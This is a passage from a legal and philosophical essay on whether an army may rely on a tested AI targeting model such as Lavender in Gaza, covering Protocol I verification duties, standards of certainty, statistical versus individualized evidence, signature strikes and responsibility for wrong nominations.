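The main rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, 1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under the verification duty in Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that they are attacking military objectives and not civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one. Article 50 requires them to treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian, and Article 52 contains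 a similar presumption for houses, schools and other buildings that civilians normally use. Article 51 prohibits attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective.

Israel and the United States have not joined the Protocol, but customary international law, the rules that states follow because they consider them binding, applies to them too. In 2005 the ICRC published a study of the rules it considers customary:

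| Rule | Protocol | ICRC's customary list |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only fighters and military objects | Articles 48, 51 and 52 | Rules 1 and 7 |
| Do everything feasible to verify the target | Article 57 | Rule 16 |
| Treat a doubtful person as a civilian | Article 50 | No separate rule, but the study discusses doubt under Rule 6 |
| Make no indiscriminate attacks | Article 51 | Rules 11 and 12 |

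Not every government accepts the ICRC's version. According to Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, the American and Israeli definitions of precautions leave out the word "all" and the Protocol's requirement of "constant care" for civilians. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, report that the 2016 edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that the presumption of civilian status was customary, a position they disagree with. The Pentagon updated the manual in 2023, so a legal adviser should check the current text.

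Protocol I mainly covers wars between states, and Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024) notes that the parties disagree about whether the war in Gaza is one. The answer probably matters little for the verification duty, which Wolf considers likely to be customary law in both kinds of war, but it matters more for whom an army may attack.

### Whom the law allows an army to attack

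The ICRC says that in a war against an armed group, an army must distinguish fighters from people who take no direct part in the hostilities. Lawyers disagree about who counts as a fighter. Schmitt, a law professor, and Schauss, a US Army lawyer, think an army may attack any member of an organized armed group except medical and religious personnel. In guidance published in 2009, the ICRC took the narrower view that only members with a "continuous combat function" lose their protection from attack. An army may attack anyone else only while they are taking a direct part in hostilities.

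In the earlier invented sample of 300 files, if a commander told his lawyers that the model was 90 percent accurate, that figure would measure affiliation with Hamas, which isn't a legal category. The share of lawful targets would be 75 percent on Schmitt and Schauss's view and about 60 percent on the ICRC's.

In their Verfassungsblog article, Lisa Wiese and Charlotte Langer go further than the ICRC. They argue that if Hamas members don't have the legal status of combatants, an army may attack them only while they are actively fighting, not while they sleep at home. On that view, even a perfectly accurate list of members would not justify bombing their houses at night. Many states would reject this because, according to Schmitt and Schauss, they hold that any member is a lawful target.

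Article 62 of the Protocol requires armies to respect and protect civilian civil defense organizations and their staff, including rescue workers. B. said the Israeli army sometimes broadened the definition of an operative to include these workers, but doing so would not give an army any more right to attack them.

### What "feasible" means

No army can be certain about every target, so the duty to verify targets requires only what is feasible. Wolf reports that lawyers usually define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military needs. He concludes that a precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff, greater danger to troops or missed targets.

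The verification duty is unusual because an army can leave out a precaution that would be too burdensome, whereas it can't bomb a civilian building on purpose for that reason. The attack must still meet the minimum standards for distinguishing civilians from military targets and avoiding excessive harm.

Wolf gives the example of a precaution that halves a model's errors. If 20 of every 100 nominations are wrong, the precaution spares ten people per 100 nominations. If only one in 100 is wrong, it spares one person per 200, and the army may be entitled to decide that the delay isn't worth it. With the 10 percent error rate reported for Lavender, halving the errors would have removed 1,850 people from the peak list of 37,000, which would justify a considerable delay.

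The reported accuracy therefore affects which further checks the law requires. If a flawed test overstates a model's accuracy, further checks will seem less valuable, and the army may skip some it was obliged to make.

Feasibility also depends on how urgent the attack is. A soldier may have seconds to decide about a man running toward his checkpoint, but an officer deciding whether to bomb a junior militant's house usually has longer. The militant may leave in the meantime, but officers reportedly attacked men at home because they were easier to find there, so there would probably have been another opportunity. Spending three minutes on each of the 37,000 names would have taken each soldier at the target center about six hours. It would be hard to call this infeasible unless the army had reason to believe that such a check would find almost nothing.

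The army could reply that it had too many names to check, although it could have nominated fewer people. Below the article in Opinio Juris, a former American military lawyer named Cox gives a better version of this defense. He writes that having a lawyer review every target file is a best practice but isn't always possible, especially in a war as intense as the one in Gaza. Article 57 doesn't mention lawyers, so he is probably right that an army can sometimes do without their review, but somebody still has to establish that the target is a militant. Cox's own career also suggests that reviews matter, because he says he took part in thousands of them and several times averted attacks that would have killed civilians.

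### The argument that testing counts

Wolf makes the strongest legal case for giving the test some weight. He notes that other writers, including Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey, have concentrated on the human operator, particularly the operator's lack of time and tendency to defer to the machine. Wolf also considers the steps before a nomination reaches the operator. Officers first decide which groups are lawful targets. They then choose how to assign people to those groups and which signs to use, make the assignments, and finally identify and find each person. A mistake at any of these steps can kill a civilian, so Wolf concludes that the duty to verify applies to all of them.

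He cites the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war. The planners had mistaken the embassy for another building, not decided that an embassy was a lawful target. If the duty covered only the legal decision about a building, an army could carefully decide which factory to bomb and then lawfully send its pilots too high to tell that factory from the one next door.

Wolf sees measuring a model's error rate as the first precaution an army can take with it. Until the army knows that rate, it can't tell how many people another precaution would spare, or whether the model is too inaccurate to use.

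He also points out that an army doesn't need to make a separate legal decision about every fighter. It may decide that all active members of a group are lawful targets, as American forces do when they declare a group "hostile" and then attack members they have positively identified. This gives only limited support to approving a model as a whole, because the army must still establish that each man belongs to the group, and Lavender could get that wrong.

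Soldiers already use indirect signs to verify targets. A uniform, for example, is good evidence that a man belongs to the enemy's army, and his membership makes him a lawful target. Wolf argues that the weaker signs a model combines can also be used to verify targets if together they are reliable enough. The army tests the model to find out whether they are.

One could go further and argue that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't specify who must do it. Wolf sees no inherent reason why software should make more mistakes than people. If a model were more accurate than tired analysts, an army that had it but didn't use it might even be neglecting a feasible precaution.

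But "everything feasible" means that if testing the model and reading the files are both feasible, the army has to do both. Wolf's own principle that the duty applies at every stage leads to the same result, and he concludes that the operator "remains central, for both legal and ethical reasons".

He gives less support for this conclusion than for his other claims. In his analysis, operators are useful because they catch wrong nominations, so an operator who caught none would only slow the army down. Under Article 57, it is more natural to ask whether that operator would catch more with better evidence or more time, and to provide them if feasible, than to treat this as an argument for removing the operator.

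### The argument that the army must verify each person

The Protocol's wording supports the view that testing isn't enough. Under Article 50, if there is doubt about whether "a person" is a civilian, that person must be considered a civilian. Article 57 requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that "the objective" is not military. If testing were enough, an officer could approve an attack on a man without opening his file, and evidence in it that the man is a rescue worker would not become apparent.

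Article 36 of the Protocol separately requires a state that adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A test on several hundred files would be useful evidence for this general review, although software that only makes recommendations may not count as a weapon, means or method. But Article 57 still applies to every attack with a weapon that has passed the review, and it would be odd if a target-generation model were exempt.

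The ICRC's customary law study, as Schmitt and Schauss quote it, calls for a careful assessment of the situation when there is doubt and adds that one "cannot automatically attack anyone who might appear dubious". A standing permission to attack everyone above a cut-off score looks very much like an automatic attack. Wolf lists the ICRC's April 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General among publications that stress the need to verify targets when using AI systems in armed conflict. According to Verfassungsblog, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch have warned that officers who use such systems settle into a routine and no longer feel that they are making life-and-death decisions.

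Andersin, writing for the Lieber Institute, argues that checking only whether a target is male can never satisfy the principle of distinction, even if officers do it only occasionally. Wiese and Langer see possible breaches by three groups: the engineers who chose the training data, the commanders who approved the lists without further review, and the officers who barely checked each name. Commanders must prevent violations by the people under them, and a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so neither could escape liability by blaming the software. Wiese and Langer stress that they aren't making a final judgment on any particular attack.

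Israeli law also sets a strict standard. In its ruling on targeted killings, the Israeli Supreme Court said that the army needs information "which has been most thoroughly verified" (quoted in Just Security).

Even if the model has been thoroughly tested, the officer can't tell from the test which names are wrong. That information may be in a file the army already holds, which he could open in a minute. According to Just Security, an army can violate its duty to gather intelligence through negligence or willful ignorance, for example by failing to obtain available information that is crucial to protecting civilians.

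The comparison with uniforms has the same weakness. A soldier who shoots at a man because of his uniform can also see whether he is wounded or has his hands up.

Other lawyers consider the software lawful as long as people verify its suggestions. In a 2024 essay on Lavender and the Gospel, Schmitt, as quoted by Wolf, says that an analyst could do the same work by hand, though usually not as quickly or as comprehensively. If so, the software mainly changes how fast an army can sort its intelligence, and whether an attack is legal depends on what officers do with the result. Gal Dahan and Tal Mimran, two Israeli academics, defend the IDF on similar grounds. According to Opinio Juris, they describe these tools as "a very preliminary" part of a process in which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine each recommendation. Mimran says that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject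 targets.

Dahan and Mimran's argument defends reviewing each target, not approval based on a sample. How convincing it is depends on whether officers actually examined the people on Lavender's list in October 2023. Opinio Juris suggests that Dahan and Mimran describe how the process ought to work, while Abraham's sources describe what happened.

### How certain an attacker must be

Critics could argue that if a list is known to include one civilian in every ten men, there is doubt about every man on it, and Article 50 therefore protects them all. Schmitt and Schauss reject this because armies have always attacked some targets despite a little doubt, and a rule against any doubt would contradict that practice. The diplomats who negotiated the Protocol debated the provision but didn't settle how much doubt is too much.

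The agreed minimum is that an attack can't be based on speculation. Even the 2016 Pentagon manual, which denied that the presumption of civilian status was customary law, didn't allow attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". Testing the model therefore has some legal value, because an army that attacks people based on a score it has never tested is close to speculating.

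Governments and scholars have proposed standards above that minimum. British doctrine presumes that a person is a civilian if there is "substantial doubt", but this does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan needed "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. In 2013, the US government adopted a policy of "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. An expert manual on air and missile warfare sets the threshold at doubt that would lead a reasonable attacker to hold back.

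Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor, borrows the standards that American courts use to judge police searches:

| Target | Proposed standard |
|---|---|
| Enemy soldiers and equipment | Reasonable suspicion |
| Objects that civilians normally use | Probable cause |
| Civilians who take a direct part in fighting | Preponderance of the evidence |
| Unconventional targets away from active fighting | Something like clear and convincing proof |

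Preponderance means more likely than not. If a list is 90 percent right, a man on it easily meets that standard and may meet a stricter one. This is awkward for critics of Lavender, because analysts working from thin files might not be more accurate. If the law required only a minimum probability, a sound test could show that most lists met it.

However, the average can hide people who don't meet even the preponderance standard. In the earlier example, most of the people just above a loose cut-off were civilians. An army that wants to rely on probabilities therefore needs a separate accuracy figure for each range of scores.

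Adil Haque, another law professor, would allow an attack only if the attacker reasonably believes that the person is a combatant and has decisive evidence for it. That evidence must clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is a civilian, and it must be substantial or reliable enough to justify holding any belief at all. No percentage can fully express this standard. Suppose an officer knows only that a man is on a list that is 90 percent right. The man is probably a militant, but nobody has looked at the evidence about him, so Haque could say that the officer ought to suspend judgment. If the officer had heard the man discussing his unit on the phone, he would have a reason to believe that the man is a militant. The weakness of Haque's standard is that two officers may disagree about whether evidence is substantial, and nobody can check their answers the way they can check an error rate.

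Schmitt and Schauss express targeting decisions as formulas to show how the considerations interact, but warn against using the formulas mechanically. They think the acceptable amount of doubt varies with the circumstances, and they don't propose a threshold. The ICRC's 2009 guidance takes a similar approach and mentions the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation, and the harm a mistake would do to the attacker's own forces or to protected people.

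By these criteria, a 90 percent probability could be enough for a soldier under fire but too low for an officer planning to bomb a house. A junior militant asleep at home is usually not an immediate danger, and bombing the house may also kill his family. An army could still set a minimum percentage for any attack and also require evidence about the individual. Investigators could then check the figure, but commanders could not treat it as sufficient.

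### When a list becomes indiscriminate

Wolf suggests that using a model with an extremely high error rate may amount to an indiscriminate attack if the operator doesn't correct the errors, but he gives no figure. In the invented population, where 3 percent of people are militants, a list of random names would be 3 percent right, and attacking it would be indiscriminate by any standard. A list that is 90 percent right is 30 times as accurate. Officers who use it are also aiming at a named man in a particular house, so it would be difficult to prove that their attacks were indiscriminate just because 10 percent of the names are wrong. The argument is much stronger if a lower cut-off and other changes have left most of the names wrong, as in the worst case of the earlier drift example, where precision fell to 43 percent.

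A more promising charge is that the army attacked civilians directly. The law allows attackers to kill some civilians incidentally if the harm isn't excessive compared with the military advantage. But a man the model listed by mistake isn't an incidental casualty, because the officers meant to hit him. The army can't justify killing him by pointing to the nine militants it killed elsewhere.

An officer who makes an honest and reasonable mistake about a target usually hasn't broken this rule, because military manuals judge him by the information available to him. Defenders could add, correctly, that every commander who approves hundreds of attacks knows that some will be mistakes, whether or not he uses software. But when analysts have done everything feasible, the remaining errors are ones they couldn't reasonably have avoided, whereas approving a model leaves some that an analyst could have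 found by opening the file. Andersin argues that continuing to use a flawed system without safeguards, when civilian deaths are foreseeable, is unlawful.

### Estimating the people in a house by averages

The Israeli army reportedly used a similar shortcut to estimate how many civilians were in a building, which Just Security calls "statistical proportionality". The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors, each covering several city blocks. Software estimated how many phones were active in each sector and compared this with phone and Wi-Fi use before the war. Officers then assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. If half of a sector's people seemed to have gone, they counted five people in a building that had once housed ten. They usually didn't watch the building to check who was inside.

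The estimated total for a sector could be right even if the estimate for every building was wrong. Suppose ten buildings each housed ten people before the war, and half of those people have left. The software estimates five people in each building. But people often shelter together, so the remaining 50 may be in two of the buildings, with 25 in each. If the limit for a junior militant is five civilians, an officer would approve a strike on any of the ten buildings, including the two with 25 people in each.

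The article also mentions that phones stop working when the power or the network fails, and that small children don't carry them. It adds that population figures in data the army had published online, apparently by mistake, matched a ten-year-old census.

Sampling Lavender's nominations gives an estimate of how many people on the list are militants, but the verification duty concerns the particular man whose house the army is about to bomb. During the Second World War, Allied mathematicians used the serial numbers of captured German tanks to estimate that Germany was making 246 a month. Intelligence reports had put the figure at 1,400, and German records later showed 245. Even with such an accurate estimate of total production, an officer couldn't have known whether there was a tank in a particular barn.

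Just Security concludes that an army cannot lawfully give a general authorization to attack without considering reasonably obtainable intelligence about civilians, because it must take feasible precautions before every strike. The article rejects the likely defense that better intelligence wasn't feasible, arguing that drones covered all of Gaza, which is only about 25 miles long, throughout the war and that the army could observe any building within minutes. It accepts that observation may have been impossible in some cases, perhaps many, especially early in the war. An investigator would need flight records to test either claim.

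The article's argument for reviewing strikes afterwards applies to testing. It reports that the army rarely counted the dead after a strike and that Israeli and American officers warned it that the method was inaccurate. Checking the results is a feasible precaution in its own right, according to Just Security, because there is no urgency once the strike is over. No clear treaty rule requires such reviews, so the article relies on the duty of constant care, which doesn't appear in the American or Israeli definitions.

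The same reasoning applies even more strongly to identifying targets. For civilian harm, Article 57 refers to the losses that an attack "may be expected to cause", so an attacker has to make an estimate anyway, whereas a person either is a lawful target or isn't. However, the army reportedly tested Lavender on several hundred people before relying on it, while the occupancy method seems to have had no comparable check.

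### Testing alone, a 20-second look, and full review

Suppose an army has tested a model soundly and found it 90 percent right. It wants to bomb a junior militant at home, and nobody is in immediate danger from him. The main legal views lead to these results:

| View | Test alone | Test and a 20-second check that he is male | Test and full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The army must verify each person | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful if he is confirmed as a fighter |
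| The army must take every precaution worth its cost (Wolf) | Unlawful if a useful check was feasible | Unlawful if a better check was feasible | Usually lawful |
| The required certainty depends on the circumstances (Schmitt and Schauss) | Probably not certain enough | Probably not certain enough | Lawful if the remaining doubt is reasonable |

The results in the table come from applying each view to the three cases, which the writers themselves have not ruled on. Every result assumes that the strike would not cause excessive harm to people near the target.

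The views give much the same answer here about testing alone, though for different reasons. They diverge when time is short. If software spots rocket launchers as they fire at a town, and reviewing each one would give the attackers time to fire again, Wolf's approach and Schmitt and Schauss's could both allow an army to rely on a tested system. The first view would be harder to satisfy. The army would also have better reason to trust a model that recognizes launchers than one that recognizes militants, because launcher recognition is much easier to test.

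The 20-second check has some legal value in Wolf's analysis, but in the earlier example, a check of who now had the phone took the same time and caught far more errors. An army that could make the better check without taking more time would find it very hard to argue that the better check wasn't feasible.

Full review satisfies the verification duty on every view in the table if the review is genuine. If the analyst reads only the records that produced the score, whether the army did everything feasible depends on what other evidence it could have consulted. The analyst must also apply the right legal definition, and someone must still confirm that the targeted man is in the house.

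An adviser asked to approve anything less should write down which further checks the army considered, how long each would have taken, and why the commander rejected them. If the only reason is that the model had passed its test, the commander hasn't shown that the checks weren't feasible.

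## Whether a reliable model can replace judgment about each person

The law does not let an army rely only on a test of the model when a useful check of each person is feasible. But the main treaty dates from 1977, and governments could change the rules if they decided that a well-tested model protects civilians better than analysts do. Whether they should is a moral question that depends partly on why it seems wrong to kill a man because of a statistic.

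### The argument from fewer errors

The best case for relying on a model is that human analysts can't be certain about targets either. An analyst decides that a man is a militant from calls, sightings and informants, all of which sometimes mislead, so he is estimating probabilities even if he never writes them down. He may also be exhausted or want revenge. If software makes fewer mistakes than he does, an army that insists on using him is choosing to kill more people by mistake.

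Suppose an army wants to attack 900 militants. With a model that is right 90 percent of the time, it attacks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. With analysts who are right 85 percent of the time, it has to attack about 1,059 people, 159 of them wrongly. If each strike also kills five bystanders, the army kills 354 more people by choosing the analysts, and it is hard to see how the commander could justify that choice to their families.

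Devitt (2022) expects that AI may assess targets more reliably than people by combining many kinds of data, including some that people can't perceive, such as infrared. The article on Verfassungsblog says that a well-programmed system could recognize protected civilian buildings more quickly and accurately than officers can, and could remove some unintentional human bias. These are predictions about what good systems could do, and neither work compares a system's performance with that of analysts.

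The argument holds only if the model beat the analysts in a fair comparison on the same cases and has not drifted since, and if the army does not use the time it saves to attack many more people.

The hardest condition to meet is that the model must do better alone than it does with a reviewer. In the earlier example, a reviewer who read 1,000 nominations caught 50 of the 100 mistakes and wrongly rejected 45 militants. Without him, the army would carry out 95 more strikes, which would kill 50 wrongly nominated men and, at five per strike, 475 bystanders. Removing him would save lives overall only if the 45 militants would otherwise kill about 12 people each. Some fighters do kill that many, but a junior man whom the army can find again next week probably won't.

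The argument that the software makes fewer errors is therefore much stronger when the alternative is analysts working without it than when the alternative is a reviewer who can take names off its list. The argument would succeed in the second case if the reviewer's rejections were no better than chance.

### Gatecrashers, taxis and lottery tickets

Even if a model met all these conditions, some philosophers would say that a high probability isn't enough to justify acting against a particular person. Their debate began with trials. In *The Probable and the Provable*, L. J. Cohen (1977) imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organizers issued no tickets, and nobody can say whether one spectator, A, paid or climbed over the fence. They sue him for the price of admission. The probability that he didn't pay is 50.1 percent, and a plaintiff in a civil case usually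 needs only to show that his claim is more likely true than not. Cohen thought it would be plainly unjust for A to lose. He pointed out that if A lost, the organizers could also win against everyone else, and collect 1,000 admission fees when 499 people had already paid.

Courts have refused to rely on this kind of evidence. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), a draft chapter by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, describes the case of Betty Smith. A bus forced her off the road in Winthrop, Massachusetts, one night in January 1941. She couldn't identify the bus, but only one company was licensed to run buses on that route. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider her claim, and the state's highest court agreed, because the bus might have been a private or chartered one.

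Approving a model has the same structure as the rodeo lawsuit. A list's 90 percent accuracy counts equally against everyone on it, so an army that acts on it for one man has the same reason to act on it for all 37,000, including the 3,700 it expects to be wrong about. The man on the list is also worse off than A, the rodeo defendant. Cohen wanted courts to treat a trial as a contest between the strengths of two cases, in which a party who loses unfairly has failed to put forward the best case he could. A man on a target list can't put forward any case, so he depends on the army to look for evidence in his favor.

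In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson tried to work out what statistical evidence lacks. In her example, a taxi causes an accident on a night when six in ten of the taxis in town belong to Red Cab. That makes it 60 percent likely that Red Cab is to blame, but most people would hesitate to make the company pay. They would hesitate less if a witness said the taxi looked red, even though witnesses make mistakes. Thomson's explanation is that a red taxi would have caused the witness to see red, whereas the company's share of the taxis has no such connection with the accident. Evidence can also concern a cause of the accident. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that turned into a drunken brawl that evening, the party would help explain why one of them caused a crash.

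Thomson argues that without a causal connection of this kind, a jury that reaches the right verdict has only been lucky. She thinks jurors need something that guarantees the defendant's guilt, and that they should be surer of having it when a mistake would do more harm. If someone asks whether there is cold chicken in the icebox, it is fine to say yes from memory, because a mistake would only send him to the kitchen for nothing. If he would suffer something terrible by relying on a wrong answer, one ought to get up and look. An officer who approves a strike without opening the target's file has not made this kind of check. But Thomson also counts the loss from failing to act, and in a war that loss can be large.

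Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, offer a different test, based on whether a belief is "sensitive". A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. For example, someone holds a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. After the draw, but before he hears the result, he doesn't know that he has lost, although he would be foolish to bet on having won. If he reads the winning numbers in a newspaper and they aren't his, he does know, even if the chance of a misprint leaves the same one-in-a-million probability that he is wrong. Had his ticket won, the newspaper would most probably have printed his numbers and he would have changed his mind. The odds would have been the same even if he had won, so they would not have changed his mind.

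By this test, a verdict against A is insensitive, because the count of the seats would have been the same if he had paid. Enoch and colleagues use a more extreme rodeo, a stadium event where only ten people in 1,000 bought tickets, and it still seems wrong to convict one spectator on that basis. Raising the probability to 99 percent doesn't remove the problem. (Philosophers dispute the details. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, defend their test against Michael Pardo, who thinks the law should ask instead for "safety", which means roughly that the belief could not easily have been false.)

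### Schauer's reply

*A Ride on the Blue Bus* became part of a book by Schauer (2003), *Profiles, probabilities, and stereotypes*, about whether it is fair to judge members of a group by what is statistically true of the group. He thinks the rodeo case is about generalization and the numbers are incidental. Most spectators at the rodeo didn't pay, just as pit bulls are more dangerous on average than other dogs, although many, and probably most, are harmless. Ordinary people, insurers and police officers constantly act on generalizations like these.

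Evidence that seems to be about one person also relies on generalizations. Liu and Liang (2020), in *What It Means to Respect Individuality*, quote Schauer's remark that "what appears to be an individualized analysis is simply an aggregate of stereotypes". Their example is overhearing someone call another person "sweetie", which suggests that the two are a couple only because people who talk that way usually are. Similarly, an analyst who hears a man discussing his unit on the phone infers that he belongs to one because people who talk like that usually do.

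Thomson accepts that all evidence may ultimately rest on statistics, but replies that statistics can make someone more or less sure that a causal connection exists, and he still needs the connection itself. A witness who often mistakes green taxis for red ones gives weak evidence, but it is still evidence about *this* taxi. Schauer is right that statistics and individual evidence can't be cleanly separated. But some generalizations are still better than others, and an officer has to ask whether he could easily get a better one.

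Another explanation in the draft chapter is more useful to an army. The chapter suggests that courts may demand direct evidence to reduce the number of errors that all-or-nothing decisions produce. Under the usual rules, a court can't order a company to pay 80 percent of the damages when there is an 80 percent chance that it caused the accident, so it has to decide all or nothing. A statistician would let the rodeo's organizers collect 51 cents on the dollar from every spectator, but courts don't do this.

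Killing is all or nothing, but an army can do other things in proportion to a score. It can watch a man with a high score for longer than one with a low score, and it can arrest him where it controls the ground. *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical and Individualized Evidence* (2021) suggests that the problem with relying on statistics alone may come from a general constraint on rational inquiry, not from a deep defect in statistics. If so, an officer who has a high score for a man but hasn't opened his file has good evidence, but has stopped looking too soon.

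### What phones, addresses and contacts show about a man

A score built from a man's phone changes, contacts and changes of address at least draws on facts about him, and no one at the rodeo had such facts about A. But the conclusion that he is a militant depends on his resemblance to known militants, and he could resemble them in these ways for very different reasons.

If a man changes phones to hide from Israeli intelligence, his membership in Hamas explains the changes, and they are evidence about him in Thomson's sense. If he lost one phone in an evacuation and gave another to his wife, the same database entries have nothing to do with Hamas. A change of address can likewise mean that he is hiding or that his building has been bombed.

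Contacts are harder to interpret. Thomson points out that the driver in her example had good evidence that a taxi had caused her accident, but none that it was red, because she couldn't see its color. Similarly, daily calls to a battalion commander are good evidence that a man knows the commander, but he could be the commander's deputy, his brother or a doctor treating his mother. An officer needs evidence that would be different if the man were only the commander's brother, such as what he says on the phone.

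Statistics can supply evidence of the right kind. Thomson's own example is an employer whose workforce differs sharply in racial makeup from the local population. The figures are evidence that the employer intends to discriminate, and that intention would explain why it turned down a particular applicant. A model might similarly detect the effects of membership, such as calls that pass down a chain of command just before an ambush. It would then provide better evidence than an equally accurate model that mostly detected who lived near militants. An army could find out which kind of model it had by checking which signs contribute most to the scores.

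The sensitivity test gives the model's defenders some support. In the invented population, the model nominates only 0.2 percent of non-members. If a nominated man hadn't been a member, the model would most probably not have nominated him, just as the newspaper would most probably have printed the right numbers. His place on the list is therefore more like a witness's testimony than a company's share of the taxis. But the 90 percent figure is insensitive, because it is the same for every man on the list.

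However, the 0.2 percent is an average over 970,000 people, most of whom have records that look nothing like a militant's. If a member had never joined, he would still have the same brothers, neighbors and perhaps telephone, so he would not be an average resident. Suppose that 1,500 non-members share a home or a phone with a militant and that the model nominates 1,000 of them. The model would probably give the same answer about these people whether or not they had joined, so an officer learns very little about them from a nomination.

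Enoch and colleagues also distinguish the two kinds of evidence by how people react when each turns out to be wrong. If a reliable witness names the wrong bus, people want to know why. If a bus is attributed to a company because that company owns 70 percent of the buses, and it turns out to be someone else's, the natural response is "you win some, you lose some". One of Abraham's sources said the army treated mistakes "statistically", which is the second attitude, even though the system's mistakes did have explanations, such as a phone that had changed hands.

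### Signature strikes

The United States was killing people because of patterns in their behavior well before the war in Gaza. Officials called an attack on someone whose identity they knew a "personality strike". A "signature strike" targeted people whose names they didn't know but whose behavior matched a pattern they associated with militants, such as training at a camp or moving weapons. The CIA greatly expanded signature strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas in 2008, and the Obama administration continued them there and later allowed a form of them in Yemen.

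Defenders of signature strikes had a serious argument, which was that a rule requiring names would protect any militant who stayed anonymous. Soldiers rarely know the names of the people they fight, and nobody thinks they should learn the name of a man who is firing a mortar at them before they shoot back. The strikes also killed some important militants by chance. In June 2015, one in Yemen killed Nasir al-Wuhayshi, the leader of al-Qaeda's branch there, and American officials told reporters that the CIA hadn't known he was among the men it attacked.

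Critics objected mainly to the choice of signatures. The New York Times reported in 2012 that some State Department officials thought the CIA's criteria were too lax, and joked that the agency took three men doing jumping jacks for a training camp. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2013 that some signatures, such as transporting weapons or training in an al-Qaeda camp, could justify an attack under the laws of war, but that others could not, including being a man of fighting age in an area where militants operated and associating with known militants. By that standard, the contacts and shared chat groups described in published accounts of targeting software are among the weakest evidence, because they show association rather than fighting.

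A signature can also correctly identify a site without revealing who is there. In January 2015, a strike near Pakistan's border with Afghanistan killed two hostages of al-Qaeda, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. President Obama said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had led officials to believe that the site was an al-Qaeda compound with no civilians. They were right about the compound, but they didn't know that the hostages were there. They also didn't know about Ahmed Farouq, an al-Qaeda leader who was killed in the same strike.

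Signature strikes are only a partial precedent for approving a model's whole list. The operators didn't know the identities of the people they attacked, but they watched those particular people, sometimes for days, and judged what they were doing. Under model-level approval, an army may know a man's name, his number and his family's address without anyone having watched him do anything. Defenders of signature strikes who compare them to shooting at a man who has a mortar can't use the same argument for a list of men asleep at home.

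The American practice is also poor evidence that patterns work because, according to the Times, the administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths.

### Who judged the man on the list

When an army bombs a man whom a model wrongly nominated, several people have made decisions, but perhaps none of them decided that he was a militant. The commander who approved the model judged its list as a whole. The commander who approved the strike judged its timing and the danger to the neighbors. The officer between them confirmed that the target was male. Each could say that it was someone else's job to establish who the man was. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that software which nominates targets lets people hand over the decision about who might live or die, while software that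 only sorts intelligence doesn't necessarily do so. They also admit that sorting software can make the same mistakes.

Human rights groups fear a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can be held liable. Wiese and Langer deny that such a gap exists. They don't accept that officials can blame the software, and they add that giving up control may itself break the law. This is a good answer to the question of whom to blame, but a commander can be to blame for 3,700 wrong nominations without having thought about any of the people nominated.

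Devitt's conditions for moral blame help divide responsibility for a wrong nomination. To be blamed, a person must know the situation he is deciding about, be able to intervene and be free to choose. Someone who was badly informed isn't to blame unless he kept himself uninformed. An officer who has 20 seconds and instructions to treat the list as an order probably doesn't meet these conditions. An officer who adds 1,200 names to the tracking software on his own initiative comes much closer to meeting them, and so does one who notices a problem with a file and says nothing.

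The commander who approved the model best meets the conditions for responsibility, since he had been told that its error rate was 10 percent and could have required more checks. Devitt calls an action reckless if a person foresees harm and does nothing to prevent it, so whether the commander was reckless depends on what he did about the errors. Because he knew to expect them, he can't call the resulting deaths accidents. The engineers share the blame if they hid a weakness or trained the model on rescue workers without telling him.

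Requiring an officer to sign for each target doesn't by itself fix this. Devitt expects the public to punish the operators after a disaster, while those who built and deployed the system escape. She describes good soldiers whom militaries have "cooked" by putting them in situations where they can't make sound decisions. A signature from an officer who had no time to read the file would identify someone to punish, but it wouldn't mean anyone had judged the target.

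Devitt also treats the military itself as morally responsible, because its rules and procedures shape what its soldiers do. She acknowledges the objection that an organization can't feel guilt or shame, although people often blame companies. Holding the military responsible is useful for compensation and reform, but an army that accepts blame as an institution should still name the person who set the rule.

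Someone has to judge individually whether a man at home in civilian clothes belongs to the enemy's army, because his membership is in doubt. A defender of the model could reply that war has never involved judging each person, since a commander who shells a trench doesn't consider the soldiers in it one by one, and some of them may be cooks or unwilling conscripts. But the commander already knows that they belong to the enemy's army because they are in its trench and wearing its uniform.

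### Whether someone must be able to give a reason

Suppose two armies choose targets with equal accuracy. An officer in the first can tell a dead man's family that soldiers heard the man giving orders to fighters on the phone. An officer in the second can say only that the man was on a list that was right nine times in ten. Many people would feel that the second army had treated the man with less respect, because its reason applies equally to everyone on the list, including the one in ten it expected to be innocent. The first army's reason may be false, but it is about him, and his family could try to disprove it.

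Enoch and colleagues have a powerful reply to arguments of this kind. They ask whether a parent would choose for her children a criminal justice system that convicts people only on evidence that amounts to knowledge, or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think preferring the first would be a kind of fetishism. A parent in Gaza would surely also choose the army less likely to kill her son by mistake, whatever justification its officers could give afterwards.

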